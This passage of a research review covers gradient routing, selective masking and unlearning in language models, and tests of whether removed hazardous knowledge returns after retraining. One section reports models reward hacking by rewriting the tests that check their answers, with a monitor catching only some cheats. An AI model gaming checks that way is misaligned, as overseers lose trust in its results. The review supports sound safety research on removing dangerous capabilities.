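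Using dropout during post-training also helped, as did *replay*, which mixed 1 percent of the general web text back in. In the smaller models, both reduced later forgetting even when combined with early exposure. At a billion weights, dropout still helped, but replay alone had little effect on how much of the specialized skill survived. In one test at that size, where post-training used an instruction collection called FLAN, early exposure did not improve the trade-off between old and new skills. It did help with a newer instruction collection.

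Feng and colleagues found a related pattern in OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, although they couldn't control its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on chemistry and compared examples that this version had initially predicted equally well. It forgot about a quarter as much on examples that the base model had already predicted well. The facts in editing experiments are at the opposite extreme, because the original model usually gave a high probability to a different answer.

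## Knowledge confined to chosen weights by gradient routing

Lo and colleagues searched a finished model for the neurons that represented place names, and after they pruned those neurons, other neurons came to represent them. With gradient routing, the developer instead reserves some weights before training starts, controls the updates so that a chosen kind of knowledge collects in those weights, and deletes them later.

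Routing is an edit to how training updates the weights, and it normally stays on for the whole run. The deletion is a second edit, which came at the very end in the main experiments. These experiments therefore show fairly directly whether knowledge stays confined during a run. They are less direct evidence of whether a deletion made partway through training would last, because the deletion was tested mostly by short, deliberate retraining on the deleted material.

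### Reserving, routing and deleting

In ordinary training, the gradient from each example updates every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to multiply parts of that gradient by a mask, a number that depends on the example. A value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and 0 blocks it. Unlike pruning masks, which remove weights, these masks only limit updates, so the model still uses all its weights for every prediction.

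To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Add new units with random weights to some of the feed-forward layers.
2. Train the whole model from scratch. On tokens from the forget set, weaken or block the updates to the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new units, then fine-tune for a few steps on the retain set to repair the disruption.

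They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights and 400,000 children's stories. The forget set contained every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 units to each of the first five layers and set the masks token by token. The original units were updated as usual on words common in all the stories, such as "the". On "tree", updates to the original units were multiplied by −0.75, which trained those units to predict the word worse.

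### Absorption

Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering only if the forget data is incompletely labeled, since fully labeled data could be left out of training. Any forget examples that a filter misses train the whole model, but with routing, some of what the model learns from unlabeled examples may be stored in the reserved region.

Cloud and colleagues named this effect *absorption*. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the reserved region. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled examples, so the model makes smaller errors on them and the other weights receive less gradient to learn the same thing.

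In one test, they trained a model with 303 million weights and routed only the word "California", sending its gradients to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

A small calculation shows how strongly absorption depends on the network's structure. Suppose the reserved region contributes *a* to an output and the other weights contribute *b*. The target is 1, and half of the forget examples are labelled. Labelled examples update only the reserved region, while unlabelled ones update both the region and the other weights.

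If *a* and *b* are single adjustable numbers that start at zero, every unlabelled example raises both by the same amount. On average *b* grows half as fast as *a*, and training ends with *a* at two thirds and *b* at one third. Deleting the region removes *a* but leaves *b*, and with it a third of the knowledge.

Now suppose each contribution is the product of two equal weights, as in the two-weight unit from the pruning example, so it grows in proportion to its current size. If both contributions start at 0.0001, the region has to grow almost 10,000-fold to reach the target. The other weights receive half as many updates, so their contribution grows only by the square root of that factor, about 100-fold, to 0.01. Deleting the region now leaves 1 percent of the target. With a filter, the unlabelled half of the data would have trained *b* alone, and *b* would eventually have reached 1.

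That last 1 percent still makes relearning much faster. Starting from 0.01, *b* reaches 0.5 in about half the time it would need from 0.0001.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw a difference of this kind in practice in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Reserving a LoRA adapter confined behaviour less well than reserving separate units. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add together, which resembles the first version of the calculation. In the limiting case, unlabelled examples update both adapters identically.

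*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for absorption. The researchers trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, using a refined form of routing that confined Spanish to a small set of reserved weights. They then turned off all the masks and measured the size of the gradient from each held-out story, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved weights, and English stories mainly updated the others.

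The result is less clear for the unreserved weights, where gradients from Spanish stories were nearly as large as those from English ones. Size alone therefore can't explain why so little Spanish ended up there, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that gradient direction also matters. The model had trained with perfect labels, so the test shows which weights unlabelled examples would mainly update once confinement is established, but not how confinement develops while labels are missing. In exploratory runs with toy tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation in gradient sizes.

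The failure of an alternative design indirectly supports the proposed mechanism. Cloud and colleagues tested separate feed-forward modules for forget and retain data, with only one active at a time. This design worked only when every forget story was labelled. The forget module was inactive on unlabelled stories, so it couldn't reduce the model's errors on them.

### The first retraining tests

After deleting the tree-story units, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forget stories. They compared it with a model trained on filtered data and with one edited by RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to the forget set.

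With complete labels, the filtered model resisted retraining best, and retraining undid most of RMU's effect. The routed model ended with a higher forget loss than the RMU model, but it was also worse at predicting stories in general, and the two were about equal after a correction for that. With incomplete labels, the routed model did better than the filtered one before and after retraining, though it got worse on the retain set as Cloud and colleagues routed more data.

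In the second test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology papers and by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion harmed general ability at least as much as knowledge of virology. The model recovered most of its general ability after 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text. The fine-tuning also improved its predictions of virology text, so some of the initial increase in loss there came from disruption rather than missing knowledge.

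They then retrained the model on two virology passages for 20 steps. The loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on virology and 0.03 nats above it on web text. This comparison favoured the method, because two repeated passages teach much less than the varied web text used for the repair. The team later reran the test with the original training mixture, which contained some virology. The loss on web text returned almost to its original level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats higher. Of the early tests, this rerun comes closest to deleting the region and resuming the training run, and the surviving effect was small.

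### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' refined method, *selective gradient masking*, reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer and divides the training data into three groups.

| Data | Model used for the prediction | Weights that the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled retain | Reserved weights set to zero | Other weights only |
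| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

Training on the second group teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them disrupts it less. The third group can contain forget data that the labels missed, and the method relies on absorption to handle that data.

The original method blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers. This also changed the gradients that reached earlier weights, and it still allowed forget data to update some matrices. Selective masking computes the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that the example is not allowed to update. The change made a large difference when Shilov and colleagues trained both versions on Wikipedia. The model trained with the original method finished at about the level that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

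### How much leaks into the other weights

*Leakage* measures how much the unreserved weights learn from unlabelled forget data. To estimate it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and measured how well a model predicts Spanish after training on a given number of Spanish tokens.

In one masked model, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second token count divided by the first, which here is 0.7 percent. For a filter that misses the same text, leakage is 100 percent by definition.

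Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million weights, and leakage fell consistently as size increased. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the reserved region made up a smaller share of them because its width was the same in every model. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of model size, amount of training text and the region's share of the model, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

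The true leakage may be higher than these figures. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss even if the model still has the underlying knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results by adjusting the model's output biases, but not in their leakage measurements. They also measured leakage immediately after the deletion, which may not reveal whether the model can relearn the deleted material faster. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than biology is from medicine.

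### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues treated articles classified as biology, 3.7 percent of the tokens, as the forget set. They labelled 10 percent of the remaining text as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units, or about 1.7 percent of the model's weights in total.

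They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a lot of biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the masked one.

The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38 percent less training.

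| Subject | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Other subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. It set back performance on other subjects by the equivalent of about 5 percent of the training compute (the article also gives 6 percent). The filtered models improved on those other subjects because they trained on them during the steps freed by filtering.

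However, the masked model already had an 85 percent penalty on biology before the deletion. It had never learned the subject well, probably because the reserved region was so small and no other part of the model could learn from labelled biology articles. In this experiment, routing mostly prevented the model from learning biology, and the deletion removed the little it had learned.

With a larger region and looser masks, the penalty was 30 percent before the deletion and 88 percent after it. This looser version is a better test of removing something a model knows, but the relearning experiment used the strict version.

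### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the deletion would last by fine-tuning all the weights on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model edited with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
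| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Masking, reserved weights deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The weak-filter model is close to a model that never learned biology, although it will have picked up some from other articles. The masked model recovered about as slowly as the weak-filter model, while the RMU model recovered about seven times faster. To catch up, the masked model needed the equivalent of two thirds of the dataset's roughly 137 million biology tokens. It should have needed far fewer if much of the knowledge had remained in the other weights.

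The masked model was somewhat worse than the filtered ones on general subjects, which could by itself have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general loss matched the masked model's (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one) and retrained them on biology in the same way.

The masked model took about as many steps as the earlier weak-filter checkpoint. Its biology loss was higher than the strict-filter checkpoint's for only about the first 100 steps. Its loss also fell faster than the weak-filter model's at first, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

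The check makes general degradation an unlikely explanation, but the masked model may still have relearned biology slowly because it knew less about related subjects. It was much worse than the weak-filter model at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and knowing these subjects should make biology easier to relearn. The strict-filter model, which knew even less about them, was also slow to relearn biology. A fairer comparison would match the models on related subjects as well as general ones.

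The test also covers only concentrated retraining. Half of the fine-tuning text was biology, compared with 3.7 percent of the original data. If only the number of biology tokens mattered, the original mixture would supply 92 million of them in about 2.5 billion tokens, or two thirds of the dataset. Learning rarely scales that simply, but based on this estimate, a resumed run without any filter could restore the model's knowledge of biology before it ended.

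### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. Each model had four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text from one of these fields always updated that field's module, but updated the shared weights only half of the time, at random.

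Performance was measured as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. The most complete comparison of relearning comes from a small model trained on children's stories, with particular story topics as the forget sets.

| Method | Forget topics, after removal | Forget topics, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and deletion | 0.77 | 0.86 |
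| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Gradient routing again gave results close to those of filtering, and fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. The ratios start high because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps it predict another.

In the experiments with larger models and the four technical fields, the routed model stayed close to the filtered one at every size, and both resisted retraining better as they grew. Part of this trend may come from the test itself, because Roland and colleagues always retrained on about half a million tokens, which was a smaller fraction of the original training data for larger models. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights.

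Their results also support absorption. When they labelled only half of the data for an 800-million-weight model, the compute ratio on removed fields was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. They don't know whether later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or erode the separation.

### Routing during reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues used routing to stop models from learning *reward hacking*, or earning reward in ways the developers did not intend. They froze a finished model, added two small sets of units to every feed-forward layer, and trained only those. Answers that an automatic monitor flagged as cheating updated only one of the sets, while other answers updated both. After training, they deleted the set reserved for cheating.

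Under Adam, blocking or enlarging the gradients of a set of weights also changes the second moment *v*, which partly cancels the intended effect. Ward and colleagues therefore computed *v* from the unrouted gradients.

In one task, a model with 8 billion weights solved number puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. Before the deletion, the model used that method in up to 38 percent of its answers. After the deletion, it cheated by any method in 1.6 percent of its answers, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning, and it was still better at the puzzles than before that training. When Ward and colleagues deleted the same units from a model trained without routing, that model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

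Absorption isn't needed to explain this result. The model could already earn its reward with the recognized cheat, so training put little pressure on it to find the others, and they never became common. In some of the toy tasks, models kept using unrecognized cheats throughout training. The deletion usually removed those as well, but in a toy addition task, changing which cheats the monitor could recognize left the final model cheating about 60 percent of the time.

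### Stopping or deleting partway through a run

Gradient routing doesn't guarantee that knowledge stays confined, even while the routing continues. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small agent to reach two kinds of square on a grid, with a separate module for each. When the agent averaged the two modules' outputs, routing made them specialize early in training, but on average the specialization later faded. Confinement was stable only when another network learned to choose between the modules.

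In all of these experiments, the researchers deleted the reserved weights after the main training. If a developer deleted them earlier, cleared the optimizer's momentum, and resumed the run, the weights themselves would probably stay at zero, like those of a fully pruned unit.

The knowledge could still return through other weights, and early deletion would remove one defence against that, absorption, which requires an active region that already predicts the forget data. Once the region is gone, unlabelled biology articles update only the remaining weights, as in a filtered run. Labelled articles would need filtering or masking until the end of training, and any traces left from before the deletion would speed up relearning. If labels are incomplete, it is therefore better to keep the region until the last training step.

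Turning off the routing but keeping the region might do less harm. In the calculation above, once the region accounts for nearly the whole output, little error is left to train the other weights. This protects only what the region has already learned. New biology facts would update every part of the model, and it is an open question how much of them the region would absorb.

If a developer discovers a problem halfway through an ordinary training run, the model has no reserved region to delete. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested ways to find and remove a capability after training, in models with 67 million to 8 billion weights. No single method removed the capability selectively, withstood fine-tuning and also left neighbouring skills intact. When they gradually edited a single layer to remove skill in the programming language Perl, the models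 regained at least half of the lost performance after fine-tuning on eight examples.

Starting to route at that point may not help either. The inventors of gradient routing tried and failed to use it to remove knowledge from finished models. Ward and colleagues did start with finished models, but their 8-billion-weight model seldom cheated when routing began, so the reserved units mostly picked up new behaviour.

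One of their results is harder to classify. A model with 32 billion weights cheated on about 30 percent of coding tasks when a prompt told it to, but never did after fine-tuning with routing and deletion. This result came from a single training run and shows a change in the model's tendency to cheat, which is easier to achieve than removing its ability to cheat. Routing that starts midway therefore looks more promising for knowledge the model has yet to learn than for knowledge already spread through its weights.

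## Unlearned knowledge that returns with more training

Gradient routing works best on knowledge that a model hasn't learned yet. To remove knowledge a model already has, developers usually use unlearning. Most unlearning uses gradient updates, but it counts as an edit here because ordinary training on the data would not make those updates.

The experiments below remove knowledge from fully trained models and then fine-tune them briefly, so they differ considerably from editing a model partway through training and then resuming. The fine-tuning data ranges from the removed text itself to meaningless filler. The less related the data is to the removed knowledge, the harder it is to explain a recovery as new learning.

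### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by lowering the log probability of each token in the forget set. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, describes two weaknesses. Progress is slow at first if the model has memorized the text, and later the gradients can explode and the model can collapse. Both problems arise partly at the model's output. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the slope of log *p* with respect to that token's output score is 1 − *p*, which rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Since log *p* has no lower limit, the updates continue at almost full strength long after the model has stopped producing the text. Many versions therefore add a second loss that protects performance on the retain set.

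*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, weakens the push as it succeeds. Let *r* be the probability of a forget passage under the current model, divided by its probability under the original one. NPO minimizes

L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting, often 0.1. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. Once the passage is ten billion times less probable, it is about 0.18. For a passage of 100 tokens, that happens when each token has become only 21 percent less probable on average, so NPO eases off early.

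*RMU* changes the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. At one chosen layer, it minimizes

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the model's activations on a text, and h₀ is the original model's activations on the same text. The direction *u* is random but fixed, *c* scales it, and α sets how strongly the loss protects the retain set. Training on this loss gives later layers a similar meaningless signal for every forget text, while leaving activations on other texts nearly unchanged.

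Experiments by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that the choice of direction matters little for forgetting. They used a close variant of RMU on Mistral-7B and tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent. Accuracy fell from 55.7 to 25.5 percent when they added a random direction to the activations, and to 25.0 percent when they added one associated with truthful answers. Removing a random direction only lowered it to 51.1 percent. They explain that a strong added signal overwhelms the activations and interferes with the model's access to what it knows. The knowledge could still be in the weights, but these drops in accuracy don't show whether it is.

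### Training on the whole forget set

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call forgetting *reversible* if brief later training restores nearly all of the original accuracy on the forget set, and *catastrophic* if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. They tested this mainly on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, using computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Each later training set was no larger than the corresponding forget set.

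After a single removal request, one training pass over the forget set typically brought accuracy on it back to about 77 percent, close to the original 78.9. The table shows the results after many successive requests. The original retain accuracy was 65.5 percent. The WAGLE method restricts unlearning to the most influential weights.

| Unlearning | Learning rate | Later training data | Forget accuracy, before → after later training | Retain accuracy, before → after later training |
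|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 0.000005 | Forget set | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 0.00003 | Forget set | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| NPO, 100 requests | 0.00003 | Forget set | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent with WAGLE, 50 requests | 0.00002 | Half of retain set | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
| Gradient ascent with WAGLE, 50 requests | 0.00004 | Unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

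In the first row, the model seemed to have lost nearly everything, yet both scores recovered. The forget score alone is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because the model had just trained on those passages and could have relearned them. The retain score is better evidence because the later training contained none of the retain set. Its jump from 6 to 65 percent means that most of that ability was still in the model when it had almost stopped showing it.

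With a learning rate six times as high, gradient ascent did damage that the same kind of training couldn't repair. Accuracy before the later training hardly distinguishes the two cases, but activations do. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between each model's activations and the original model's, averaged over the layers. On the forget set, it was about 12 in the recoverable case and 133 in the other.

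The label "irreversible" needs some caution, because the later training may have done harm in the high-rate experiments. After only six requests at that rate, one model still scored 77.0 percent on the forget set, but training on that set lowered its score to 61.6 percent. Gentler training might therefore have recovered more from the collapsed models.

Some models ended with a higher forget accuracy than they had originally, up to 83.8 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can act as useful regularization. A simpler explanation is that the models received extra training on the same passages. Fine-tuning an unedited copy of the model on those passages would test this.

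### Training on part of the forget set

If the later training covers only part of what the edit removed, experimenters can test the model on the rest. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 50 documents from the hazardous-knowledge forget set for five passes, or about 60 updates. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B before and after this relearning. The original model scored 69.8 percent on hazardous biology, 44.2 percent on cybersecurity and 65.7 percent on general questions. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO are variants of the methods described above, and DPO trains a model to prefer a substitute answer.

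| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

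Before relearning, RMU and Adaptive-RMU looked best, with hazardous knowledge near the level of guessing and general ability mostly intact. They also had the largest reversals, averaging 27 and 30 percentage points respectively over the two subjects, compared with 16 for NPO and 6 for DPO. Their reversals were larger because they had removed the most knowledge, not because they were more fragile. Every method in the first five rows lost at least 97 percent of its effect on biology.

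After relearning, the RMU model correctly answered about 465 more of the biology test's 1,273 questions, which is more than nine for every document used in relearning. The documents are unlikely to have taught all of those answers, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

Gradient ascent appeared to resist relearning only because it had destroyed the model, whose general score was close to guessing before and after relearning. Even this kind of collapse doesn't guarantee that knowledge is gone. Gradient ascent also reduced another model, Zephyr-7B, to guessing on general questions, but that model regained an average of 17 percentage points on the two hazardous subjects. Qwen3-32B regained almost nothing after most methods because they had hardly lowered its scores. A small recovery is therefore weak evidence that unlearning lasts unless the edit had first removed the knowledge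 and left the rest of the model working.

TRIAGE also measures how much unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to each weight, in the hope of detecting problems that test scores miss. Across the 11 Llama models that went through relearning, those with larger sensitivity changes on the forget set tended to recover more of the unlearned knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.65). Much of this correlation probably comes from including models that unlearning had barely changed, which had nothing to recover. Among the five methods that changed the model without wrecking it, DPO produced the largest change in sensitivity but the smallest recovery.

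### Why one half of a fact can bring back the other

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether a model could recover unlearned facts that its later training never mentioned. They used the small language model Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. After using gradient ascent to remove knowledge of ten authors, they trained the model on material that named only one book by each. The model then named the authors' other books in 40 percent of cases after 30 updates, but in only 20 percent after 60, as it started to overfit to the titles in its training data. Recovery was also harder after longer unlearning.

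Hu and colleagues showed how this can happen using lists of first names. They made Llama-2-7B memorize lists in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never followed. This training still made the model more likely to produce "Mark" after "Anthony".

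Recovery depended on how often the pair had appeared in the lists. After 17 updates, the model produced the pair in every test if it had appeared seven times, in 23 percent of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so once "Anthony" became likely again, the other name did too.

### Training on related public text

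To test hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on general background text from public sources that did not contain the answers to the test questions. GPT-4 rated Zephyr-7B's free-form answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain loss, or NPO, it scored between 1.0 and 1.7. After training on the background text, all three unlearned models scored between 5.1 and 5.2.

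RMU gave a more mixed result. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8 to 30.9 percent under unlearning and returned to 48.1 percent with more training. The rating of free-form answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers were still a single repeated token. Someone who looked only at the free-form answers would have concluded that the edit was durable, even though the model had regained most of its lost multiple-choice accuracy.

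Some of the recovery in written answers may come from improved general fluency. The models unlearned by gradient ascent often produced broken text, and training on any coherent English could help with that, as web text did for Cloud and colleagues' routed model. Hu and colleagues trained on gibberish as a control, which restored nothing on the multiple-choice questions. But gibberish is incoherent as well as unrelated, so coherent text on an unrelated subject would be a better control.

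### Shared wording can matter more than shared subject

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, separated the effect of the later training's subject from the effect of its form. They took a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned all 4,000 TOFU questions and answers, and removed its knowledge of ten of the 200 authors. The test questions gave details such as an author's birthplace and birth date, and asked for the author's full name.

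One later training set contained questions about other facts concerning the same ten authors, such as their genre or awards. The other contained questions about full names in the same format as the test, but only for authors the model was meant to remember. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the removed names, although the set mentioned the authors by name. Training on the second set brought names back within a few updates. After unlearning with SCRUB, which alternates between disrupting the forget set and repairing the retain set, training on the second set could restore all the names.

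The names returned because the answers all followed a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on the template much more than on the name that followed. Training on questions about other authors made the template likely again, and the name came back with it, much as "Mark" came back with "Anthony". When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget questions in varied ways before unlearning, the suppression no longer fell mostly on the template, and the names stopped returning.

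This is strong evidence for TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform. The effect may be weaker for hazardous knowledge, which appears in scientific papers with no such template.

### When unrelated text restores nothing

Some unrelated training had almost no effect on unlearned knowledge. In Hu and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge, the unlearned model answered 24.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Further training on related text raised this to 47.8 percent in English and 43.8 percent in German, while training on gibberish left it at 25.1 percent.

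Xu and colleagues report a similar result in the last row of their table, where training on unrelated text raised forget accuracy from 27.8 to only 31.5 percent. They call this "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without catastrophic damage, the ideal outcome for unlearning. But they did not retrain this model on the forget set, so the result shows only that the forgetting withstood a weak test. Retain accuracy had also fallen by 14 points and hardly recovered, so their description of the damage as not catastrophic is generous.

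Yoon and colleagues found an exception on a benchmark of questions about Harry Potter, where training on "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much unlearned knowledge as training on text about Harry Potter. They trained on each dataset for the same number of updates and recorded the best score reached along the way. An earlier comparison had used more updates for larger datasets, which partly explained why text on the right subject had seemed to work better.

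Yoon and colleagues attribute the exception to form, since by their measure the filler resembles the test questions about as much as the Harry Potter text does. But the measure, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, gives both a low similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, so similarity doesn't convincingly explain why either worked. The scoring may matter more, because it compares the wording of each answer with the original model's. This kind of score can rise when a model starts writing normal sentences again, whether or not its facts are right.

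### Ruling out new learning

Recovery within 60 updates sounds fast, but without a never-learned baseline it is weak evidence that knowledge remained.

Such a baseline is easy to build with TOFU, because its authors are fictional and models learn about them only through fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues took a model fine-tuned without the ten removed authors and gave it the same later training. It produced none of their names during 47 updates on either dataset. Hu and colleagues used a rougher control, the original Phi-1.5 before any training on TOFU. After training on the same material, it named none of the missing books. In both experiments, the knowledge the unlearned models recovered must therefore have survived in their weights.

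Knowledge from pretraining is harder to test. Ataee and Triantafillou note that full retraining is generally infeasible for modern language models, and Hu and colleagues have no retrained model to compare against for hazardous knowledge. The best substitute is a small model trained from scratch. Shilov and colleagues used this approach and found that a model unlearned with RMU regained biology knowledge much faster than a model trained on filtered data learned it.

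Results on TOFU may not carry over to pretrained knowledge either. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that undoing a short fine-tuning run can take little change to the weights, while removing a broad ability may take much more.

### Unlearning partway through pretraining

None of these studies applies unlearning to an intermediate checkpoint and then resumes pretraining, so they support only rough predictions about that case.

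Unlearning would probably not last if training continued on the original, unfiltered data. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 60 updates on 50 documents were enough to undo it, although a pretraining stream would take longer because the relevant material is more diluted.

Filtering the forget set out of the remaining data would help, but training on the rest could still reverse the unlearning. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the questions that restored names came from the retain set, which a filtered run would keep. Unlearning also tends to damage knowledge of related subjects. In the TRIAGE tests, the RMU model answered 58 of 100 ordinary computer-security questions correctly, compared with 82 for a model that another method had left practically unchanged. Resumed training on harmless computer-security text would tend to repair that damage, and the repair could bring back the hazardous knowledge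 too.

A long filtered run might also make knowledge that unlearning has only hidden fade, like the invented facts in the OLMo runs. Brief relearning tests on finished models would not detect this. But if the hidden knowledge no longer affects the model's predictions, the gradient may barely change it. Pretraining also uses larger steps. The highest learning rate in the unlearning runs by Xu and colleagues was less than a tenth of OLMo 2's peak rate, so a resumed run could move the weights much further, either towards restoring the knowledge or towards erasing it.

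A direct test could use a model as small as the 124-million-weight one described at the start, and would take no more than a few weeks. Experimenters could save a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, unlearn one topic, and resume the run twice, once with that topic filtered out of the data and once without the filter. They would also need an unedited copy for each branch and a baseline model that never learned the topic. Testing all the models at intervals, and giving temporary copies the same brief retraining on the topic, would show whether the topic is returning, fading or only hidden.

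## Unlearning designed to withstand more training

Ordinary unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, and a short fine-tuning run can bring it back. Several newer methods try to prevent this by controlling which parts of the model change during unlearning, preparing the model to withstand later fine-tuning, or replacing its weights with partly random ones. Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem, because the model never learns the material.

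Apart from filtering, these methods mostly start from finished models, and their tests are short fine-tuning runs. None of the tests resumes pretraining, so they are better evidence about brief retraining than about edits made partway through training.

### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, asked which parts of a model's internal activity unlearning changes and which parts relearning restores. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.1-8B, each a list of 4,096 numbers, on every token of the forget set. They applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the outputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, or *dominant components*, accounted for most of the variation.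 The many remaining directions are the *minor components*.

For each component *v*, they calculated how much of the change relearning reversed:

recovery = ((h after unlearning − h after relearning) · v) / ((h after unlearning − h originally) · v)

Here *h* is the block's output. A value of 0 means relearning reversed none of the change, and 1 means it reversed all of it. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. The changes along minor components were smaller, but relearning reversed less of them. NPO, RMU and other unlearning methods showed the same pattern.

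To explain this, Xiao and colleagues analyze a simplified, linear version of training, in which

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If ten steps restore 90 percent of a dominant component, a component with a hundredth of the variance regains only about 2 percent in that time and needs 1,000 steps to reach 90. The displaced weight in the first toy example behaves in the same way when the loss is nearly flat.

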